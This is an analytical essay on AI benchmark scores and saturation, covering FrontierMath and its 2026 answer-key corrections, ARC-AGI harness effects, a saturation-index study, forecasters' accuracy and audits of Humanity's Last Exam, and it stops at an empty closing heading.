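The rows labelled v1 and v2 aren't directly comparable, because version 2 has corrected answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* dates that version to June 12, 2026. The corrections account for part of the jump between 38% and the September scores. All the Tiers 1–3 rows predate the corrections. Scores within version 1 could also change later. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and gave several models credit they had missed. GPT-5 Pro got credit for one more problem,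 which would take it from six to seven, or 15%.

Epoch AI also raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, between the 29% and 50% scores on Tiers 1–3, so some of that 21-point rise may come from the larger budget. The table leaves out OpenAI's first scores for o3 and o3-mini, which OpenAI produced without Epoch AI. Epoch AI suggests that those scores may differ from its own because OpenAI used a more powerful harness or let the models compute for longer. It also suggests that the choice of problems may explain the difference, since OpenAI tested on an early set of 180 and Epoch AI on a later set of 290.

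#### Solved once and solved reliably

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to henry. This brought Epoch AI's running tally of problems solved by any model in any run to 100%, but GPT-6 Astra itself scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

The running count can be far ahead of the best score. In October 2025 models had solved 57% of the FrontierMath problems at least once, almost twice the best single-run score of 29%. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent tries is

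1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries. The count of problems solved at least once therefore depends on how many runs people have made as well as on how good the models are, and it never goes down. Epoch AI uses it to forecast progress, reasoning that if a model can produce the right idea even once, later models are more likely to produce it reliably. This worked well for Tiers 1–3, where models had solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025 and a single model solved 50% the following year. The count was of little use as a forecast for Tier 4. In January 2026 it was 17 of 48 problems, or 35%, only two problems above GPT-5.2 Pro's own score, and eight months later the best score was above 97%.

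Accounts from two problem writers suggest that luck and shortcuts don't explain the whole rise. Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, wrote one of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. Hass then proposed a harder version, and Epoch AI found that the model solved that too. Jay Pantone of Marquette University wrote the last problem to be solved. Pantone said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

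There are only 41 problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. A score of 40 out of 41 has a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to just under 100%. (This is an exact binomial interval, because the simple standard-error formula is unreliable this close to the maximum.) Claude Fable 5's score is 90.2% according to henry and 87.8% in OpenAI's table, a difference of one problem.

Progress on unsolved mathematics was much slower. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

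### Puzzles that people can solve

HLE and FrontierMath require knowledge that few people have, whereas the ARC-AGI tests, built by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, are puzzles that ordinary people can solve and that models at first could not. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it.

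Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* reported in May 2025 that o3 had scored 3% on the test of that name. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that when its test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers the next big change, in September 2026. Two months later ARC Prize tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* has the score for Claude Fable 5.2. The harness column matters most in this table.

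| Test | Model | Date | Score | Harness | Run or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% | not given | Chollet and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 92.5% | not given | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | not given | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | not given | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Frontier models | March 2026 | under 1% | standard | ARC Prize |
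| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 7.8% | not given | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 30.2% | not given | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | standard | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | adapted | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | standard | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | standard | Mowshowitz |
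| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | adapted | ARC Prize |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can keep only the notes it has written between moves. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

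ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same set of unpublished games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Adapted harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
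| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The model's worst score with the adapted harness is 34 points higher than its best with the standard one. This comparison isolates the effect of the harness better than most because the model, the games and the tester are the same. The adapted runs were also about 3.7 times as fast, and they used half as many tokens on the games the model solved with both harnesses.

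Which score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argues that its settings better match real-world performance and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The adapted score seems the better guide to what a model can do for customers, because people use models with their developers' features switched on. But it can't be compared directly with the scores of March 2026. On the standard harness, scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

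ARC Prize also compared the model with people. Before launch, it tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. At maximum effort on the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many.

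ARC Prize found that once a frontier model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here even after models could finish the games, because a model might need far more trial and error to learn the rules. One way the model played efficiently was by inventing a compact shorthand in its notes for object positions and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

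In another experiment, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG, which also let the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The people in the baseline had no such tools and no notepad, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

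### Months from release to 25%, 50% and 90%

The next table gives the number of months from each test's first publication to the first dated score above each threshold, using the scores already mentioned. These figures are upper limits, because a model may well have crossed a threshold months before the first score above it in the tables. A dash means that the date can't be determined from these scores.

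| Test | First published | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | at release | – | 48 or fewer |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | guessing rate | 10 or fewer | 34 or fewer |
| HLE, no tools | January 2025 | – | 22 or fewer | not in 22 |
| HLE, with tools | January 2025 | – | 20 or fewer | not in 22 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 11 or fewer | 19 or fewer | – |
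| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6 or fewer | 14 or fewer | 14 or fewer |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 16 or fewer | 16 or fewer | 16 or fewer |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 6 or fewer | 6 or fewer | not in 8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | March 2026 | 6 or fewer | 6 or fewer | 6 or fewer |

(For ARC-AGI-2 the starting date is that of the paper.)

For MMLU and GPQA the first threshold means little, because guessing alone earns 25%. A fairer comparison subtracts what guessing would earn:

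score net of guessing = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Adjusted for guessing, GPT-3's 2020 score on MMLU falls from 43.9% to 25%, so a model had already reached the first threshold when the test came out. The o1 preview's score four years later falls from 92.3% to 89.7%, just under the last threshold. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra falls to 94.7%. FrontierMath scores need no adjustment, because the test's makers kept the chance of guessing an answer below 1%.

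Models appear to have reached 90% sooner on newer tests, but much of this pattern could come from the release dates alone. MMLU took up to 48 months, GPQA Diamond up to 34, ARC-AGI-2 up to 16 and Tier 4 up to 14. OpenAI's table of September 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra at 95% or higher on Tier 4, ARC-AGI-2, GPQA Diamond and the adapted version of ARC-AGI-3. If one generation of models reaches 90% on several tests at once, the newest test will always appear to have lasted the shortest time. The figures are better evidence of a large jump in ability during 2026 than of a steady trend in which each new test lasts half as long as the one before.

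HLE is an exception to the pattern of tests lasting less and less time. It is older than ARC-AGI-2 and Tier 4, yet by late November 2026 its best score with tools was still below 80%. Its breadth may be one reason. Much better mathematical reasoning can help a model on every FrontierMath problem, but HLE also requires knowledge of subjects such as hummingbird bones and Palmyrene inscriptions. Errors in the answer key may be another reason, since they would keep even a perfect solver well below 100%.

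Comparisons of speed within a single test can also be unreliable. OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort", so a model run at six effort settings has six chances of a high score. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the adapted harness for ARC-AGI-3 average 98.3%, but OpenAI reports the highest, 99.9%. That score came from the "high" setting, and the two more demanding settings scored lower, so chance probably played some part. The difference between the average and the best score is small when both are close to 100%. On the standard harness it would be 18 points, between an average of 44.7% and a best of 62.7%, though most of that gap comes from the extra effort itself.

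### How long benchmarks last

Three or four famous exams are a small sample, and people noticed them partly because they were so hard. Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks more systematically. They found 190 in 61 reports on new models that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and they also searched for highly cited benchmark papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably up-to-date leaderboard, and required those from the developers' reports to appear in at least five reports. After adding some less common kinds, such as multilingual tests, they had 60 benchmarks between one month and 114 months old. 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark and checked each other's entries.

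If R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by its standard error, their saturation index is

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The rise with age was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included all the main properties.

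The study covers benchmarks at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how long a typical one lasts. Measuring that would require following benchmarks from release and recording when each one saturated. The selection rules also favour benchmarks that last, because one that saturated within months might never have appeared in five reports or kept an up-to-date leaderboard. The study does show that saturation within two years was common before HLE and FrontierMath were two years old.

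Applying the index to three of the exams brings out a weakness in it. The calculation here uses Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, Scale AI's leaderboard for HLE and the five models in OpenAI's table for Tier 4:

| Test | Best score | Fifth-best score | Index, default setting | Index, full number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5% | about 94% | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| HLE, no tools | 54.8% | 44.5% | 0.34 | below 0.01 |
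| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6% | 73.2% | 0.18 | below 0.01 |

By default, the index ranks HLE as more saturated than Tier 4, although the best model fails nearly half of HLE and almost none of Tier 4. The index measures how closely the leading models' scores are bunched together, not how much room is left above them. When Epoch AI and OpenAI call Tier 4 saturated, they mean that the best model has almost no room left to improve on it. Tier 4 can still distinguish weaker models from GPT-6 Astra, but it can't show whether the next model is better.

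The table's last two columns differ because the default setting uses the square root of the number of questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category on their five-level scale, which runs from very low to very high saturation. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this setting, while findings about which benchmarks are more saturated than others depend on it much less.

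Those findings are mostly discouraging for test designers. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Tests with open-ended answers did no better than multiple-choice and other closed-answer tests. Multilingual tests were no more durable than English-only ones after Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for age. They had looked more durable before the adjustment, but they were on average 16 months younger. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

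Writing questions with experts seemed to help, since such benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as one that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. But in OpenAI's table of September 2026, five models from two companies score between 97.5% and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series.

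## What mathematicians and forecasters expected

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, Epoch AI published interviews with four mathematicians: Fields medalists Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and Evan Chen, who coaches students for the International Mathematical Olympiad. All four found the problems exceptionally hard. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes Tao as saying that "in the near term" basically the only way to solve them, without a real expert in the field, was to use a semi-expert such as a graduate student, perhaps working with AI and algebra software.

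The medallists reviewed only part of the test. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Epoch AI as saying that they saw "some of the research-level problems", which made up about a quarter of the set. A month later OpenAI announced a score of about 24% for its o3 model. That score did not prove Tao wrong, because o3 could have reached it on the easier problems alone. But his remark had failed by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly all of Tier 4, whose problems were meant to be harder still, with no graduate student involved.

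The interviews also covered when AI would be able to do mathematical research by itself. Borcherds guessed "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely within three to four years, but possible within a decade if someone invested on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Gowers expected AI to eventually do everything a human mathematician does. Borcherds put little weight on claims that AI would never really understand mathematics, having heard strong chess players say the same about computers 20 or 30 years earlier.

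Tao doubted the shorter timescale because he thought mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with AI. He and Chen also saw a shortage of training data as an obstacle. Some research areas have only a dozen relevant papers, and mathematicians publish finished proofs but not the failed attempts that students learn from. Epoch AI suggested that reinforcement learning might get around this shortage by training models to improve their own chains of reasoning, as OpenAI had done with o1. None of the four mathematicians had mentioned this method. Models trained this way later set most of the records on FrontierMath.

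Tao's three to four years run until late 2027 or 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, though Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a dispute over who deserves credit for the method. Tao's assessment of AI had already changed by then. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that he compared an OpenAI model to a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" in September 2024, and called current models "ready for primetime" in March 2026. But he still expects people working with AI to dominate the field "for a lot longer", according to Hvylya's *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think, Tao says*.

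### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Binksmith and colleagues ran a survey that asked: "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" It was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people took part, of whom 353 answered this question. Their median forecast was 40%. The actual figure was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

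The overall median forecast was close to the actual result partly by luck, because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the forecasts changed sharply. Before the announcement, when the best score was 2%, the median forecast was roughly 10%, about 30 points too low. o3 had beaten that forecast by the end of 2024. After the announcement, the median was about 10 points too high. The early forecasters had also read Tao's remark, which the survey quoted as background, so their low forecasts were not independent of the mathematicians' opinions.

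Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 132 valid ranges, 76.5% contained it. That is close to 80%, but it is weak evidence of how well respondents judge their own uncertainty, because all the ranges were tested against the same result. If the score had been 60%, many of the ranges would have missed it at once.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, 22 forecasters answered the same question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, and their latest estimate was 42.4%. Estimates on the prediction market site Manifold were less steady. Manifold's first version of the question had four ranges for scores between 2% and 30%, but only one above that. Traders came to give the top range an 89% chance, and a new market with different ranges replaced the first. In one snapshot of the new market, traders gave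 a 38% chance to a score of 65% or more, and in another they gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. In both snapshots, they gave the range that contained the answer no more than a 12% chance.

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a more carefully chosen group of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. It told them that the best score so far on FrontierMath was 19% and asked them to predict the highest accuracy an AI model would achieve on Tiers 1–3 by three dates. It also put the question to members of the public.

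| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27.3–37.5% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41.3–70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60–90% | 50% |

The panel answered about half a year later than the AI Digest respondents, but its forecasts were less accurate, and at least three-quarters of the experts guessed too low for 2025. One likely reason is that the two groups were shown different starting scores. The AI Digest survey gave o3's score as 24%, from OpenAI's own test, while Murphy and colleagues gave Epoch AI's lower figure of 19% for o4-mini. Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was 18.7%. The final result also came from Epoch AI's tests, so the AI Digest respondents had started from a score that was too high by that measure.

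Each panellist also gave a 25th and a 75th percentile, the values they thought the result had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. For a forecast f of percentile q (written as a fraction) and an outcome x, the scoring rule charges

- q × (x − f) if the outcome is above the forecast
- (1 − q) × (f − x) if it is below

For the end of 2025, the experts' median answers for the three percentiles were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. The outcome was 40.7%, so their penalties were 4.35, 4.85 and 0.15, or about 9.4 in total. The public's answers of 20%, 27% and 35% received a total penalty of 16.3. The experts were too pessimistic about AI, but they did much better than the public, mainly because their upper figure was almost exactly right.

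### Humanity's Last Exam

When Phan and colleagues released HLE, they wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025. The best score at the end of that year was 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts. That score appears to be for the model without tools. On the exam's no-tools leaderboard, one model had passed 50% by late November 2026.

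Scores with tools may have come closer to the forecast, but Phan and colleagues didn't say whether they meant scores with or without them. They called the outcome plausible but gave no probability, so their forecast can't really be marked wrong.

A bolder forecast in the same review was clearly wrong. The X user @chatgpt21 predicted a score of 75% on HLE by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 was still just short of that in November 2026, at 74.2% with tools.

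### Do experts always underestimate AI?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

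The forecasts for 2025 were more mixed. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was almost exactly right for two of the five benchmarks, FrontierMath and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). It was 20 points too low for Cybench (hacking), about 13 points too low for OSWorld (computer use) and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified (fixing software). The respondents also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

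The respondents were not typical experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

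| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, before o3 | part of the AI Digest sample | about 10% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | part of the AI Digest sample | about 50% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, whole survey | 353 people | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, Metaculus | 22 people | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, expert panel | from a panel of 339 | 31% | 40.7% |
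| HLE, its makers | one research team | over 50% "plausible" | 37.2% |
| HLE, @chatgpt21 | one person | 75% | 37.2% |

With this many forecasts, it is easy to find a quotation that supports a particular view. One mathematician on the expert panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", which now looks badly wrong. But the same panel's median forecast was a score of 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and 23% of its members expected at least 90%. Quoting only the mathematician would make it seem that experts hadn't foreseen AI's progress, just as quoting only @chatgpt21 would make AI enthusiasts look foolish.

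### Why the forecasts missed

Some of the high forecasts came from reading too much into o3. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post, describes a conversation with Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, the day after OpenAI announced o3. According to the post, Glazer was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". The post's author later tried o3-mini, which OpenAI said could solve 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, and found it worse at school competition problems than the author had been in ninth grade. Those problems required proofs, while FrontierMath checks only a final answer. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public could, and Epoch AI's own run of o3-mini scored 11%. Glazer's expectation may have failed because FrontierMath was a poor guide to writing proofs, because the public model was weaker than the one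 OpenAI had tested, or both.

Epoch AI's review reports a similar mistake by its own author, who in May 2025 expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. Even 75% seemed reasonable, because the author took a quarter of the problems to be at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. The review attributes the mistake to o3's sudden jump and the assumption that models would find the lower tiers easy. The proportions were also out of date. By February 2025 the first two tiers made up only 60% of the problems, so a model that solved all of them and nothing else would score 60%. Murphy and colleagues gave their panel the old proportions too.

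Errors in the test can also make a forecast wrong. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and, to be cautious, allowed for errors in 10%. In June 2026 its corrected version dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Murphy and colleagues promised to judge the expert panel's longer forecasts on the original April 2025 problems if Epoch AI changed the set. If 30% of the original answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 70%, and the experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 would be too high however good AI became.

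Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers scores through the end of 2026, uses the opposite rule and counts an updated version of the test if it is about as hard. An undated snapshot of the market, with 33 traders, implied a median of about 68% and a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. OpenAI's 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra is far above that median, but the model also benefited from a corrected answer key. Someone would have to run the same model on both versions to learn how much of the forecast's error came from faster progress in AI.

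## What audits found in the answer keys

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, announced that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were probably wrong. It had used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the figure at about 29%, counting both incorrect and misleading answers. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, or some 450 questions, so the audit covered only a small part of it.

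HLE's makers replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Before the release, they had recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the student discussed it with the organisers and the question's author until they all agreed. This first round showed that certain kinds of question, such as those with rounded numerical answers, often had errors. The organisers removed or rewrote similar questions, then repeated the audit on a new sample of the same size. They estimated an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public exam. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

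A separate review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, found disagreement on about 18% of answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. The makers say this shows why one reviewer isn't enough. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence that settled the question, such as a decades-old paper. The makers also say that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which the literature may not cover. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be right without the options.

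These are fair points, but a model can lose a mark even when the contributor is right. If an unpublished experiment supports the contributor's answer but the published evidence points to a different one, a model that has read the whole literature will probably get the question wrong. FutureHouse's figure may therefore overstate the number of false answers and still be a fair guide to how many marks models are unlikely to earn. The makers' figure could also be too low, because contributors helped to settle disputes about their own questions, with prize money and co-authorship at stake.

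### An audit of the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with most of the models they tested.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several frontier models also tried each question eight times, and the auditors compared the models' answers with the key. Alibaba's own reviewers then accepted a question only if they saw positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

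In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs. Models generated others, and the internal reviewers chose among the proposals or combined them. Each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The auditors attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually settle what is correct.

Some of the errors were clear-cut. One question asked for the dimension of a certain space of differential forms on n-dimensional projective space. A standard argument gives

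(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2

and the formula in the key gave different values even for small n. Other faults were less serious. In computer science, formatting errors made up 95% of the faults in the questions themselves.

Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking, so there weren't necessarily 1,143 wrong answers. The uncertain questions weren't necessarily faulty either. Many were in engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often couldn't establish the right answer.

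The models' scores give a better idea of how many repairs mattered. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models and summarised the average gain as 7–10 percentage points on the whole exam and 30–40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Their results table covers seven of the models, on questions without images:

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
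|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

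(The gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about a point.)

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam. If its other answers stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the exam. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models. So Zhai and colleagues found a fault that could affect the score in about a quarter of the questions, compared with the makers' 15.4%. The table's last column uses 26% to estimate how each model did on the unchanged questions.

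For biology and medicine, the results agree with FutureHouse's. Among the questions in these fields that failed the first stage, 38% had an invalid answer. If the first stage accepted the same share of questions in these fields as in the whole exam, 28% of all their questions had an invalid answer.

The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63% to 28%. A model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident when the key is wrong, so faulty keys must have caused some of the poor calibration that HLE's makers reported.

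### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose that a share r of a test's questions are faulty. A model gets a share a of the sound questions right, and on the faulty ones its answer matches the key with frequency b. Then

observed score = (1 − r)a + rb

Setting a = 1 gives the noise ceiling:

noise ceiling = 1 − r + rb

As an example, take a test on which 20% of the questions are faulty and models match the faulty answers 10% of the time. Four successive models might do as follows:

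| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 42% |
| Second | 80% | 66% |
| Third | 95% | 78% |
| Fourth | 100% | 82% |

The fourth model has answered every sound question correctly, so a later model can score higher only by matching more of the key's mistakes. Someone who saw only the observed scores, which rise by 24, 12 and then 4 points, might wrongly conclude that AI was approaching a limit, with almost a fifth of the questions still too hard for it. The faulty questions also shrink the differences between models, so a true lead of ten points appears as eight.

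The value of b depends on the kind of fault. If the key is wrong, a perfect solver should almost never match it. If the question has a misprint but the key is right, a good solver may guess what the author meant. On the changed HLE questions, the models matched the original key between 8% and 20% of the time. A model that had seen the answers in training could match the original key far more often, so a score well above the noise ceiling would be a sign of contamination.

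These figures give a rough ceiling for HLE scores. If 15.4% of the answers are faulty, as the makers estimate, the ceiling is 85% for a model that never matches a faulty answer and 88% for one that matches one in five. With the 26% estimated from HLE-Verified, the ceiling is between 74% and 79%. Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest score in late 2026, got 74.2% with tools. It still had at least ten points to gain by the makers' estimate, but by the HLE-Verified estimate it may already have been close to the ceiling. In that case, the questions it missed would be weak evidence of what AI can't do.

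If half of the uncertain questions are also faulty, the faulty share r rises to about 40% and the ceiling falls to between 60% and 68%. Claude Fable 5.2 has already scored above that, so either fewer than half are faulty or the model has learned some of the key's wrong answers, which have been public since 2025.

### The FrontierMath correction

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these reports were valid, but planned a thorough human review before changing any scores. It released the corrected version a month later, on June 12. Epoch AI's changelog gives the counts:

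| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

One of FrontierMath's public sample problems contained a mistake, which Epoch AI corrected in January 2026. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, which differed from the one its author intended.

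Errors in FrontierMath's answer key may largely explain an apparent plateau in what models could solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and estimated that less than 70% of the test was within reach of the models of the time. If a third of the problems had fatal errors and models couldn't match the faulty answers, no model could have scored more than 67%.

After the correction, GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from 35% to 73%. The repairs alone can't quite explain this rise. Epoch AI scores models on the private problems, which numbered 48 in version 1 and 41 in version 2, so the scores correspond to 17 and 30 correct answers. The repairs would have raised the score most if GPT-5.5 had previously failed all 12 corrected problems and all seven removed ones, and now solved every corrected one. That would give it 17 + 12 = 29 correct answers out of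 41, or 71%, which is one fewer than the reported score implies.

A less extreme case is more likely. If all 12 corrected problems are private, 29 private problems stayed the same. If GPT-5.5's 17 correct answers were all among those 29, its success rate on them was 59%. At the same rate on the corrected problems, it would score 59% overall. The repairs would then account for 24 of the 38 points. The remaining 14 points, about six problems, would need another explanation, such as a luckier run, more reasoning effort or a different harness.

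Version 2 appears to have few errors left in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra later got 40 of the 41 private problems right. That would be very unlikely if several answers in the key were wrong, unless the corrections had introduced the same mistakes the model makes.

### When the marking is wrong

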